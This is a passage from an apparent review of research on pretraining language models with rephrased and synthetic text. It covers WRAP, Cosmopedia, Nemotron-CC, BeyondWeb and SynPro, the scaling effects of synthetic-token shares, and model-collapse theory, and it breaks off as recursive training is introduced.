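Microsoft's phi models made this approach famous in 2023 by training on billions of tokens of textbook-style material written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. According to DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025), phi models with fewer than 2 billion parameters outperformed models up to ten times their size. This was striking evidence at the time that the kind of text could matter more than the amount. But Microsoft disclosed little about how it made the data, and Maini and colleagues pointed out that the topics might have been chosen to suit the tests, in which case the textbook style would explain less of the result.

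Hugging Face's Cosmopedia (2024) was an open attempt at the same thing. Its textbooks, blog posts and stories were written by Mixtral 8x7B, a much larger model than most rephrasing needs, from topics and snippets found on the web. It has not worked well as a complete corpus. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, a model trained only on Cosmopedia averaged 10.33, compared with 13.77 for DCLM and 8.83 for the FineWeb pages with the lowest educational ratings. On TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, it scored 2.34, compared with 10.83 for the model trained on those low-rated pages. Textbook prose probably contains too few of the names and minor facts needed to answer quiz questions.

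The other drawback is the compute required. Cosmopedia took more than 10,000 GPU-hours to generate 25 billion tokens. Niklaus and colleagues later used about 14,700 GPU-hours to rephrase FineWeb pages into FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. Textbook-style text is now used mostly in hybrids, such as the textbooks that Tao and colleagues assembled from retrieved passages.

### WRAP and Nemotron-CC

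Maini and colleagues tested WRAP on C4, training models with 1.3 billion parameters for 300 billion tokens. A model trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 and 85 billion tokens of rewrites of those pages averaged 49.4% on eight general tests. A model trained on the same C4 text without the rewrites averaged 47.4%, and one trained on twice as much C4 text and no rewrites averaged 47.3%.

Two-fifths of the two-point gain comes from one test, TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. The paper suggests that Mistral may have corrected misconceptions as it rewrote the pages. That is plausible, but it fits poorly with the paper's main message that rephrasing can't add knowledge.

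The best-known result, that WRAP makes training about three times faster, excludes the compute used to generate the rewrites. Generating 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 GPU-hours. The researchers estimate that training one 1.3-billion-parameter model takes 6,000 GPU-hours, though the training speed they report implies nearly 11,000. By either figure, a developer who trains one small model spends more GPU time generating the rewrites than WRAP saves in training. The method saves GPU time overall when several models, or a much larger one, use the same rewrites. Generation has since become faster. FinePhrase's generator produced about 33 million tokens per GPU-hour, compared with 3 million for WRAP's, although it ran on newer hardware.

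NVIDIA used rephrasing on a much larger scale for Nemotron-CC at the end of 2024. It generated about 2 trillion tokens with several prompts, including ones for questions and answers, condensed versions and lists of facts. This showed that rephrasing could supply enough text to train a full-sized model, and developers still use the Nemotron collections heavily. However, some prompts worked much better than others, which became clear only when researchers tested them separately.

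### Prompts, generators and source pages

The most systematic study of rephrasing so far is by Niklaus and colleagues (April 2026). They generated more than a trillion tokens, varying the prompt, the generator and the source pages in turn. In the standard setup, the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 rewrote FineWeb pages with high educational ratings. They then trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half from the rewrites and half from original pages in the same selection. The table gives the average scores for each kind of rewrite.

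| What the generator wrote | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maths problem with solution | 15.31 |
| Table with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers (Nemotron-CC) | 14.58 |
| FAQ | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 14.30 |
| Continuation of the page | 13.73 |
| Rewrite after written planning | 13.72 |
| Condensed version (Nemotron-CC) | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrase (Nemotron-CC) | 13.14 |
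| List of facts (Nemotron-CC) | 13.11 |
| Summary | 13.01 |
| Passage restating the page's academic content (Nemotron-CC) | 11.81 |
| *No rewrites: DCLM* | 13.77 |
| *No rewrites: the same FineWeb pages* | 11.82 |

The paper compares its results with DCLM and concludes that most rephrasing adds little to good web text. That conclusion is reasonable for a developer who could simply train on DCLM. FineWeb is the better comparison for measuring the effect of rewriting itself, because its pages make up the other half of every mixture. Relative to FineWeb, eleven of the twelve prompts improved results, and even a plain Wikipedia-style paraphrase added 1.3 points.

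The choice of prompt moved the average by 3.5 points. Replacing the 1-billion-parameter Gemma with versions of 4, 12 or 27 billion parameters lowered it by at most about 0.6. A 270-million-parameter version was clearly too small, with an average of 13.80. The prompt probably matters more than the generator's size because it determines what sort of text the new model learns from, whereas the page already supplies the knowledge and the generator needs only enough skill to follow the prompt. A larger generator did help with the more demanding prompt that asks for written planning, where the 4-billion-parameter version beat the 1-billion-parameter one by almost a point.

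The average score stayed flat as the generator grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, but scores on GSM8K, a test of school maths, rose from 12.4 to 14.3, while scores on SQuAD, a reading test, fell from 53.8 to 42.1. A developer who cares about maths might still want the larger generator.

The quality of the source pages matters too, but its effect depends on what the developer mixes in. These are the scores with tutorials as the rewritten half, where "good" and "poor" refer to FineWeb's educational ratings:

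| Pages rewritten as tutorials | Mixed with good originals | Mixed with poor originals |
|---|---|---|
| Good pages | 14.30 | 13.61 |
| Poor pages | 12.99 | 9.63 |
| None, originals only | 11.82 | 8.83 |

If one half of the training mix is good, it makes up for much of the weakness in the other, but the model is poor when both halves are poor. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that source quality has minimal impact alongside strong original text. That seems overstated, since the 1.3-point gap between good and poor sources in the first column is larger than the gap between a tutorial and a Wikipedia-style paraphrase.

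Part of the benefit may come from combining two corpora. Training on tutorials made from DCLM pages gave a score of 14.77 when they were mixed with good FineWeb pages, the best result for any source. Mixing the tutorials with DCLM itself gave 13.69, no better than DCLM alone. The paper reports no model trained on the two corpora together without rewriting, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit comes from the tutorials.

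The largest gains came from a different generator, SmolLM2. Its table rewrites raised the average score by about 5 points at every model size from 0.5 to 6.2 billion parameters. The smallest model scored 14.30 with the rewrites, more than the largest scored without them (13.38). However, all the models trained on only 21 billion tokens, which is very little for a model with 6 billion parameters.

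*From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow et al., 2026) offers some evidence from outside English. For ELMOD, a German–English model, the team rated pages for educational quality from 0 to 5 and kept those rated at least 2. Qwen3-8B then rewrote 84 billion tokens of pages that had narrowly missed the cutoff, with ratings from 1.5 to 2, producing 73 billion tokens. Each page was rewritten in the style of an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog, chosen at random. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of these rewrites did about as well on German tests as models trained on pages rated 2 or higher, and clearly better than one trained on unfiltered pages.

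No model was trained on the original versions of the rewritten pages, so it is unclear how much the rewriting helped. Those pages were already the best of the rejected pages, and might have been nearly as useful as the best German pages without rewriting. The result still has practical value, since the process yields text as useful as the best German pages.

### BeyondWeb

The biggest published claims for rephrasing come from DatologyAI, which sells data curation. Its BeyondWeb method combines several kinds of rewrite, including changes of format, style and structure. The company trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens each. In the models that used synthetic text, it made up 40% of the tokens, and the rest came from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus. The BeyondWeb model averaged 63.7% on 14 tests, 7.1 points above a model trained on RedPajama alone and 2.6 points above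 one that used Nemotron-CC's synthetic text from high-quality pages. It matched the RedPajama model's final score after 23 billion tokens (7.7 times faster) and the Nemotron-CC model's after 66 billion (2.7 times faster).

Comparing BeyondWeb with Nemotron-CC is much more informative than comparing it with RedPajama. BeyondWeb starts from a carefully filtered part of DCLM, so its lead over RedPajama reflects the choice of pages as well as the rewriting. Nemotron-CC's text also comes from selected pages, and BeyondWeb's lead over it is far smaller. Neither speed-up includes the compute used to generate the text.

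DatologyAI hasn't released the BeyondWeb data, so outsiders can't easily check its results. Niklaus and colleagues tested two prompts that they attribute to BeyondWeb, continuation and summary, and neither matched DCLM. But DatologyAI used those prompts as simple baselines in its own experiments, so this wasn't a test of BeyondWeb.

The company's smaller experiments are useful even to readers who doubt its headline claim. Each trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, and in most of them good web pages made up the first half.

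| Second half of the training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The same pages again | 45.5 |
| Lower-quality pages | 45.6 |
| Continuations of pages by Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2 |
| Summaries of the same pages | 46.7 |
| Cosmopedia | 47.1 |
| Rewrites of lower-quality pages | 48.6 |
| Rewrites of the same good pages | 49.2 |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4 |

Cosmopedia does better when mixed with other data than on its own, which suggests that textbook-style text works as a supplement. A prompt asking for a one-sentence summary nearly matches Cosmopedia at a much lower cost.

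### Why rewriting helps

Summaries add no new information, so their gain of 1.2 points over repeated pages is a reasonable estimate of how much denser information helps. Density can't be the main reason rewriting helps, because other rewrites of the same pages gained three times as much. Similarly, Niklaus and colleagues found that condensed versions, summaries and lists of facts all scored well below maths problems and FAQs.

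Resemblance to the tests explains more, at least for the highest-scoring formats. Most of the top formats in Niklaus and colleagues' table contain questions with answers. SQuAD alone, a test of answering questions about a passage, accounts for well over half of the maths format's lead over DCLM and nearly all of the lead held by Nemotron-CC's question-and-answer format. The maths format raised the SQuAD score by 11 points but the maths score by only 1.5.

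DatologyAI tested this explanation using only human writing. When it raised the share of forum answers, FAQs, customer support pages and transcripts in RedPajama from under 4% to 50%, accuracy rose by just 0.9 points. Most of that gain had appeared by the time the share reached 20%. But real forum pages are much less tidy than generated exam questions, so the test probably underestimates the effect of generated questions.

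Practice with test formats can't be the whole explanation, because rewrites that keep the original format also help. In RePro, Yu and Xiong trained a small generator by reinforcement learning, which means that it tried out rewrites and became more likely to produce the kind that earned a high reward:

reward = 3 × (quality of the rewrite − quality of the page) + meaning + structure + length

A scoring model rates the quality of each rewrite. Three other terms are each set to 1 if the rewrite stays close enough to the original page in a particular respect and 0 if it doesn't, so a blog post tends to remain a blog post. Models trained on an equal mix of good pages and these rewrites scored 4% to 15% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on the pages alone.

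The remaining possibilities are varied wordings of the same content and knowledge from the generator. A model that reads one sentence ten times can memorise it word for word, whereas ten versions share little except the fact they express. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) tested this with SynPro, a successor to RePro. The models received only a tenth of the text they would normally need. Whenever a model stopped improving, the generator produced a new set of rewrites aimed at what the model hadn't yet learned. SynPro got 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens out of the small corpus as repetition did, where effective tokens are the amount of fresh human text that would give the same score in a single pass.

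Some of that gain may be practice for tests after all. SynPro also produces question-and-answer text, and its reward includes this term, with three times the weight of quality or faithfulness:

influence = loss on the rewrite before training on FLAN − loss on it after

FLAN is a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers. Rewrites that become easier to predict after training on FLAN probably resemble its tasks. The evaluation questions aren't in FLAN, but many have a similar form.

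Maini and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, or deleted words at random, in a small corpus and trained a model on it for about ten passes. Its perplexity on other human text was much worse than that of a model trained on WRAP's rewrites. Useful variety seems to require new sentences, perhaps with the facts in a different order, rather than changes to individual words.

Variety across a generator's whole output may also matter. Of 10,000 maths rewrites by Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, and there were only 40 distinct openings. SmolLM2 produced 1,897 distinct openings, and models trained on its text scored about 2 points higher than those trained on Qwen's. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the gap to Qwen's uniformity, which they call template collapse. The other generators fit this explanation less well. Gemma 3 had almost as many distinct openings as SmolLM2 but led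 to scores barely above Qwen's, while Falcon 3 had only 476 and came second. SmolLM2's developers had trained it specifically on rewriting tasks, which may better explain its higher scores.

Knowledge from the generator seems to contribute least on average. When Llama 3.1 8B continued web pages, it could add information from its training, but accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than with repetition. Stronger generators don't produce better rewrites either. DatologyAI compared four, and the one with the lowest benchmark score, OLMo-2-7B, produced the most useful text.

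In the cleanest test, the model that generated the new text had learned only from the original corpus, so it couldn't add facts from elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, found pairs of similar documents in a corpus and trained a model on that corpus to write the second document of a pair when given the first. They then used it on the whole corpus to produce new documents on related themes. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the originals and this new text did better than one trained on the originals repeated 20 times. But the new documents go well beyond paraphrase, so the experiment doesn't prove that varied wording caused the improvement.

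The generator's knowledge can still affect scores on particular tests, as the TruthfulQA results suggest for WRAP. When Yu and Xiong first trained a RePro generator on examples written by GPT-4o, scores on knowledge tests rose slightly, but the overall average fell. Maini and colleagues checked for added knowledge by measuring how closely 1,000 rewrites matched their sources in meaning, and found them similar. That method would miss small additions like the half-full jar.

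Varied wordings and test-like formats probably account for most of the gains. Their relative contributions depend on the prompt and the tests, and nobody has yet measured them in a single experiment.

### Lost detail and errors

Yu and Xiong made the most direct measurement of what rewriting loses. They took the key points of 30,000 pages and checked whether each rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted them. RePro's rewrites supported 95% of the points. They omitted up to 92% fewer points than rewrites from WRAP and ReWire, which has a 70-billion-parameter model plan each rewrite first. The worse of those two methods therefore omitted about twelve times as many points as RePro. If most of RePro's missing 5% were omissions, that method lost around half of the key points.

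These losses seem to harm the trained model. A 400-million-parameter model scored 19.5 instead of 21.7 (where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect) when the three faithfulness terms were removed from RePro's reward. Removing the terms also made the rewrites longer and more uniform in format, so factual drift may be only part of the cause of the lower score.

Loose paraphrasing may harm larger models more. In this study, WRAP's rewrites slightly improved the score of a 400-million-parameter model but lowered that of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 35.4 to 34.0. RePro raised the larger model's score from 35.4 to 36.7. A larger model can presumably learn more of the details that a loose paraphrase leaves out.

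Plain errors are also common, although their effect is harder to detect. In SmolLM2's maths rewrites, only 57.3% of the equations were correct, against 78.9% in Qwen 3's, and 23% of the supposed maths problems contained no digits. Training on SmolLM2's rewrites still gave the best average scores, which gives some support to the K2 Team's view that scattered errors do little harm. But the trained models were so weak at maths that GSM8K might not have revealed the damage. GSM8K scores also rose steadily with larger Gemma generators, which suggests that accuracy matters.

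It is less certain that rewriting pages as tables harms everyday common sense. On HellaSwag, a model trained on a mixture of tables and FineWeb pages scored 7.66, against 9.25 for one trained on DCLM. But the FineWeb pages alone, without any rewriting, gave only 7.51, so the choice of pages explains the whole deficit. Rewriting does lower the score when no originals remain, since a model trained only on Gemma's tables scored 6.05.

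Mixing in original pages can't restore every detail lost in rephrasing, because the mixture often leaves out the page a rewrite came from. Among the WRAP rewrites that passed Yu and Xiong's quality filter, 42.5% came from pages that had failed it. Any details those rewrites omitted were missing from the corpus unless another page included them.

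## How results change with the share of synthetic tokens

WRAP mixed rewrites and original pages in equal amounts, as did many later rephrasing experiments. To test whether half is a good choice, Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, with synthetic shares from 0% to 100%. A moderate share helped, which seems to contradict earlier theoretical warnings against even 1%.

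### Three kinds of text at four shares

The human part of every corpus came from Common Crawl, without quality filtering. Mistral-7B generated the synthetic part as Wikipedia-style rewrites, question-and-answer rewrites or textbooks. For a textbook, it turned a web page into an outline of ten chapters, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. This method doesn't suit every page. For example, one published outline is for a textbook on the Baltimore Orioles baseball team's spring training, and includes a chapter of injury updates.

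The main experiment compared corpora with no synthetic text, a third, two-thirds and nothing else. The researchers fitted a curve to the losses for each mix and published its constants. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training, the curves give these losses:

| Synthetic text | 33% | 67% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-style rewrites | 2.70 | 2.72 | 2.97 |
| Question-and-answer rewrites | 2.72 | 2.73 | 2.95 |
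| Textbooks | 2.88 | 3.05 | 3.65 |

Web text alone gives 2.96, and a corpus made entirely of rewrites is no better, although it is much cleaner. A mix of the two beats both by about a quarter of a point, whether rewrites make up a third or two-thirds of it. Textbooks alone are far worse than web text. Adding them to web text helps a little when they make up a third of the corpus, but at this budget two-thirds does harm.

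Kang and colleagues found that, at large budgets, a model trained on one-third rewrites and two-thirds web text reaches the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than one trained on web text alone. The shape of the loss curves explains how a difference of a quarter of a point in loss can correspond to such a large speedup.

### From a lower floor to a large speed-up

For models of a fixed size, the researchers used this scaling law:

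L(D) = E + B/D^β

In the equation L = E + B/D^β, L is the loss after training on D tokens, and E is the floor, the loss that would remain after training on unlimited text. B/D^β is the reducible loss, where B sets its size and β sets how fast it shrinks as D grows. With β = 0.3, doubling the data cuts the reducible loss by about 19%.

Suppose that web text and a mixture both have a β of 0.3 and leave a reducible loss of 0.50 after 10 billion tokens. They differ only in the floor, which is 2.50 for web text and 2.45 for the mixture.

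| Tokens of web text | Loss | Tokens of the mixture for the same loss | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 3.00 | 7.3 billion | 1.4 |
| 100 billion | 2.75 | 55 billion | 1.8 |
| 1 trillion | 2.63 | 327 billion | 3.1 |
| 10 trillion | 2.56 | 1.4 trillion | 7.0 |

To see why the speed-up grows, let R be the reducible loss that web text still leaves at a given budget. The mixture matches web text once its own reducible loss has fallen to R + 0.05, because its floor is 0.05 lower. Comparing the two amounts of data gives

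speed-up = (1 + 0.05/R)^(1/β)

At 100 billion tokens, R is 0.25, so 0.05 is a modest head start. At 1 trillion, R is only 0.126, and the same 0.05 is two-fifths of the improvement web text has left. Progress near the floor takes enormous amounts of text, so a head start there saves a lot of text. After about 22 trillion tokens, the mixture would reach 2.50, which web text never does. If the floors were equal and only B differed, the speed-up would be the same at every budget.

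The fitted curves behave the same way. For a mixture with one-third Wikipedia-style rewrites, the speed-up is about 2 times at 10 billion tokens of web text, 6 times at 100 billion and 10 times at 200 billion. The loss levels off at a floor of 2.83 for web text and 2.50 for the mixture. If both floors were the same, the mixture would be behind at 100 billion tokens, because its loss is still 0.19 above its floor, compared with 0.14 for web text.

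### A weak baseline and uncertain floors

The speed-up is relative to unfiltered web pages, which hardly any developer would use today. In a follow-up from the same group at Meta, *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing exact duplicates from their web corpus left 83% of the text and, they projected, cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 100. That factor is hard to believe, but if ordinary cleaning helps anywhere near that much, unfiltered pages are a weak baseline, and the further speed-up from rewriting could easily be less than 5 to 10 times. Niklaus and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their tutorials improved a model trained on FineWeb pages but not one trained on DCLM.

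Some of the mixture's lead may come from formatting. The web corpus contains few paragraph breaks, so a model trained on it has a high loss wherever a full stop and a blank line come next. If one test token in 200 were such a break, and the model's loss on it were 10 points too high, the average loss would rise by 0.05, about a fifth of the mixture's lead. Kang and colleagues think such gaps are too small to affect their main results, but they don't report a comparison that leaves these tokens out. They also suggest that such gaps help explain why mixtures work, since each source covers tokens that the other lacks.

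Loss was also the only measure. It could understate the benefit of question-and-answer text, which tends to help more on benchmarks, and a false date or an invented name would barely affect it. The speed-up excludes the compute used to generate the text with Mistral-7B.

The extrapolated curves are the weakest part of the study. The researchers fitted them to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and predicted the losses at 200 billion with an average error of only 0.41%. They then extended the curves to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times the length of the longest run. At that length the predicted loss depends mostly on the floor, the value at which the curve levels off, and the estimates of the floor conflict. For models with 1 billion parameters, pure textbook text has a much higher floor than web text (3.27 against 2.83), but a joint fit over all model sizes gives textbook text the lower floor.

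Ardalani and colleagues found nearly the same floor for web text (1.42) and for a mixture with one-third question-and-answer rewrites (1.41). Both numbers are low because they assume an unlimited model and unlimited data. In these fits, the mixture's advantage must therefore come from the terms for model size and data. The floor was also the least stable of the five constants. Rankings of the synthetic corpora by floor agreed only moderately across different test texts (average correlation of 0.54), while rankings by the other four constants agreed well (0.76 to 0.91).

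The speed-up at 100 to 200 billion tokens is therefore real, but it was measured against a weak baseline. It is still unknown whether the speed-up keeps growing at the training budgets of current models.

### Where "about 30%" comes from

Kang and colleagues trained about 400 more models to find the best share more precisely. The models had 200 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 1 to 50 billion tokens, with synthetic shares of 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 50% and 100%. For Wikipedia-style rewrites, the best share was about 30% at every scale. For question-and-answer rewrites, it fell from about 50% in the smallest runs to about 30% in the largest. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale, but generally stayed below the best share for rewrites.

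That list has no values between 20% and 50%, so 30% can only be a rough estimate, and "between 20% and 50%" would describe the evidence better. The exact share matters little for rewrites, where the losses at one-third and two-thirds differ by only about 0.02, but it matters much more for textbooks.

Model size may matter more than the exact percentage. At 50 billion tokens, a mixture with one-third Wikipedia-style rewrites beats web text by 0.28 in a model with 1 billion parameters, and the fitted curve puts the lead at 0.19 for a model with 200 billion. For one-third textbooks, the lead shrinks from 0.07 to 0.03. The largest model tested had only 3 billion parameters, so these projections go far beyond the data, but they suggest that larger models gain less from synthetic text. Ardalani and colleagues likewise found that mixtures consistently beat either source alone and that the best ratio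 changes with the amount of compute. The best share in a small run may not be the best in the full one.

Using a larger generator helped only up to a point. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages. The 8-billion model's rewrites were consistently more useful than the 3-billion model's. The 70-billion model did about as well as the 8-billion one on questions and answers, and worse on Wikipedia-style text. Niklaus and colleagues also found little benefit from large generators, although in their tests 1 billion parameters were enough. Kang and colleagues trained on only 5 billion tokens for this comparison, with at most 20% synthetic text, so it was unlikely to reveal any benefit from a large generator's better knowledge of facts.

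### The argument that any synthetic share does lasting harm

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a tiny fixed share of synthetic data can eventually stop a model from improving, however much more data it receives. The commonly quoted figure of 1% comes from the 2024 preprint. The published version lowers it to 0.1%.

The proof concerns linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Suppose real data follow a line with a slope of 2, and a faulty generator produces data with a slope of 2.5. If a tenth of the examples are synthetic, the best-fitting line has a slope of 2.05. With more data in the same proportions, the estimate settles at 2.05 rather than 2. The error in the slope is the synthetic share times the generator's error, so the squared error grows with the square of the share.

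With many inputs and many more examples than inputs, the result is approximately

test error = σ² × d/n + p² × c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, d the number of inputs, n the number of examples, p the synthetic share, and c² a measure of how wrong the synthetic answers are. Only the first term shrinks as n grows. The researchers call this strong model collapse, although the term is misleading because the model has only stopped improving.

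The size of the floor matters more to a developer than its existence. If σ² and c² are both 1, a synthetic share of 1% adds an error of 0.0001, and the ordinary error falls to that level only after 10,000 examples per input. With a share of 0.1%, the ordinary error takes a million examples per input to reach the floor. With a share of one-third, the floor is 0.11, and the ordinary error reaches it after nine. These figures don't translate into tokens for a language model, but in the theory a 1% share does very little damage until the dataset is very large.

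The proof also assumes that real and synthetic examples have the same inputs and differ only in their answers, and that the generator's errors are systematic, so they don't average out. The regression must fit all the examples at once, and the synthetic share must stay fixed while the total number of examples grows without limit. Most importantly, "real" data means data from exactly the same source as the test data, and anything else counts as synthetic.

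By that definition, a web crawl is also synthetic when the test consists of books, court rulings and medical papers, as much of Kang and colleagues' test does. The same algebra then shows that mixing can help. If web text makes the fitted slope 0.3 too high and rewrites make it 0.6 too low, the errors cancel in a corpus with one-third rewrites. This example is only an illustration, but it fits the pattern in which raw pages and pure rewrites score about the same and a mixture beats both. In the theory, the best share of synthetic text is zero only if the human text already matches the text the model will be used on.

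### The test on children's stories

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested their prediction on language models. They trained GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, on short stories in language that a three-year-old could understand. They then used the trained model to generate stories from the same prompts, and trained new models on mixtures of the original and generated stories, with synthetic shares between 0.1% and 100%. At moderate synthetic shares, loss fell more slowly as the amount of text grew. The researchers expected loss to stop falling eventually, but for the mixtures they had seen only the slowdown.

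The language model Mixtral 8x7B wrote even the "real" stories, so the experiment shows what happens when a weak model's imitations dilute a stronger model's text. That is a reasonable way to create lower-quality data, but it is nearly the reverse of rephrasing, in which a capable model cleans up messy pages. Kang and colleagues' rewrites also preserve content from human sources, whereas GPT-2 small had to invent each story from an opening and some names.

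In a second test, the researchers trained models with 124, 166 and 204 million parameters on synthetic stories alone. The larger models did better up to about 10 billion tokens, but beyond 30 billion the smaller ones had lower loss. This agrees with the theory's prediction that poor synthetic data harms larger models more when there are many more examples than parameters. All of these models are very small.

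Kang and colleagues reply that the theory rests on highly simplified models and that the language experiments are too simple to support such strong conclusions. They saw no sign of degradation from rephrased text in a single round of training. Their experiment can't refute a claim about unlimited data, but developers work with finite amounts. At the budgets they tested, the predicted harm from a one-third share of rephrased text is either absent or much smaller than the benefit.

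They concede too much to the theory of strong model collapse when they say their textbook results show patterns it predicted. Strong model collapse should appear at large budgets, but their textbook mixtures did worst at small ones. The mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, and according to the fitted curves, even the mixture with two-thirds would do so at around 650 billion. Only the pure textbook corpus has a higher loss floor than web text in these fits. A simpler explanation is that textbooks lack much of what the test texts contain, and a model needs a certain amount of web text to make up for it.

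### Synthetic text first, real text second

*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) shows that the order of training can matter as much as the share of synthetic data. It studies a model that adjusts its weights after each example and uses every example once, which is closer to how developers train language models. When real and synthetic examples arrive in random order, there is the same kind of error floor that Dohmatob and colleagues found, proportional to the square of the synthetic share. The floor disappears when all the synthetic examples come before the real ones, even if the share is the same.

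In the first case, synthetic examples keep pulling the weights in the wrong direction until training ends. In the second, they only determine where the weights are when the real data begin, and enough real data can correct any starting point. The analysis also gives an exact condition for when synthetic training is worth doing at all. For a single weight, it is

δ² + σ²/M < (w₀ − θ)²

θ is the true weight, w₀ the untrained starting value, δ the generator's systematic error, σ² the noise in the synthetic answers, and M the number of synthetic examples. The left side is the expected squared error after synthetic training, and the right side is the squared error with no training. If the true weight is 2 and the model starts at 0, a generator with a systematic error of 0.5 gives a much better start, but one with an error of 3 does harm however many examples it produces. Training on more real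 data afterwards reduces both the benefit and the harm.

Li and Zou compared mixing synthetic and real text at random with training on the synthetic text first. They trained a 16-million-parameter model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with synthetic shares of 30%, 60% and 90%. DistilGPT-2, a small older model, wrote the synthetic text by continuing short passages from the articles. With random mixing, the loss on real text stayed higher than that of a model trained only on real text. Training on synthetic text first reduced the gap, and at large budgets the loss came close to the real-only result.

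To test the effect of model size, the researchers fixed the synthetic share at 90% with random mixing and compared models with 16, 30 and 51 million parameters. The larger models lost more at small and intermediate budgets, relative to models of the same size trained only on real text. The researchers take this as support for their theory, in which a larger model fits the generator's errors more closely.

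Another plausible explanation is that the shortage of real text hurt larger models more, because they usually need more data. At a 90% share, a run of 393 million tokens contains only 39 million real ones, so the comparison changes the amount of real text as well as the amount of synthetic text. A control trained on the 39 million real tokens alone would help to separate the two effects. The synthetic text was also deliberately rough. The generator ran at a temperature of 1.5, which made it choose improbable words more often than it normally would. Few developers would put such text into a corpus, especially at a 90% share.

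Another of their experiments did hold the amount of real text fixed. Models trained first on 25 to 200 million synthetic tokens, then on up to 50 million real ones. When the synthetic text was less random output from the same generator (sampled at a temperature of 0.9), it always lowered the final loss, and larger amounts lowered it further. The rougher text helped only in larger amounts. Near-random text, sampled at a temperature of 4, did damage that training on real text couldn't undo within that budget.

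This is a reason for developers to save good human text for the end of training, but there is less evidence from larger language models. In the Basque experiments by Urbizu and colleagues, a model that trained on native text last did about as well as one that had a similar share of native text mixed in throughout. The advantage in the theoretical results is also clearest when the second stage contains a great deal of real text, which developers who turn to synthetic text usually lack.

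### When more synthetic text stops helping

The absolute amount of synthetic text matters as well as its share. Qin, Dong and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, studied the effect of amount using SynthLLM, a system for generating mathematical training text. SynthLLM extracts concepts from many documents, links them in a graph and prompts a generator to write about new combinations. This should produce more variety than rewriting one page at a time.

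The models improved predictably as they were trained on more synthetic text, but the gains became noticeably smaller near 300 billion tokens. Larger models needed less of it to reach their best performance. A model with 8 billion parameters needed about 1 trillion tokens, while one with 3 billion needed 4 trillion. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the larger model used about a third less compute.

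A fixed percentage is a poor rule for very large corpora because returns diminish near 300 billion synthetic tokens, although this doesn't mean that further text does harm. That amount is 30% of a corpus of 1 trillion tokens but only 1.5% of one of 20 trillion, where keeping the share at 30% would take 6 trillion synthetic tokens. Producing all of that with one method on one subject would be wasteful. A large share makes more sense when it combines several subjects, generators and formats, but Qin and colleagues' results cover only mathematics and don't show where the limit lies for general text.

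### What released models contain

Developers of finished models often use more machine text than the 30% that did best in small experiments.

| Model | Machine text in its training corpus |
|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | About 10 of 22 trillion tokens (45%), apparently not counting synthetic text from NVIDIA's collections |
| Trinity Large | More than 8 trillion generated tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text |
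| Motif 3 | About 70% of the corpus comes from NVIDIA's Nemotron collections, which are partly synthetic |
| TransWebLLM | About 93%, all of it translated from English |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. The true share for K2-Horizon is probably higher than 45%, and the synthetic share of Motif 3's corpus is unknown. TransWebLLM is a much smaller research model, and the only original text in its corpus is the English that its developers translated.

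Microsoft used the textbook approach for its earlier phi models and again for phi-4 in 2024. According to Kang and colleagues, Microsoft argues in the phi-4 technical report that textbook-style text particularly improves reasoning at large training budgets, when adding more web text helps less and less. Microsoft also acknowledges weaker factual grounding and a higher risk of hallucination, where the model confidently makes things up. This fits the very low quiz score of the model that Niklaus and colleagues trained only on Cosmopedia. The best share of synthetic text therefore depends partly on whether the developer cares more about solving problems or recalling facts.

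A model can be strong even if its developer didn't choose the best share of synthetic tokens. Developers don't train a second full-sized model that differs only in the amount of synthetic text, so it is unknown whether the model would have been better with 20% or 60%. Its quality also depends on its size, its human text, the total amount of training and everything the developer did after pretraining.

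Developers may also decide how much synthetic text to use for practical reasons. A team that has run out of good web pages will use more of it even if fresh human text would be better, and a team that can download trillions of synthetic tokens for free has less reason to ask whether it needs them all.

The K2 Team compared mixes before its main run, which is more than most reports describe. It chose the web-heavy mix because of a prediction, even though its small runs ranked the other mix higher. The team never trained that other mix at full size, so even an excellent final model wouldn't confirm the prediction.

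## What happens when models are trained on model output again and again

Most of the experiments on synthetic shares covered one round, in which a new model trained on a generator's text. On the web the process repeats, because people publish model output, crawlers collect it, and the next model trains on it and produces more. Researchers disagree about which kinds of damage from this loop count as model collapse.

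### The loop and its sources of error

The term became famous through a paper in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). In the basic version of the loop, model 0 trains on human text and generates a dataset of the same size. Model 1 trains on that dataset and generates another, and so on. Errors enter at each step in three ways:

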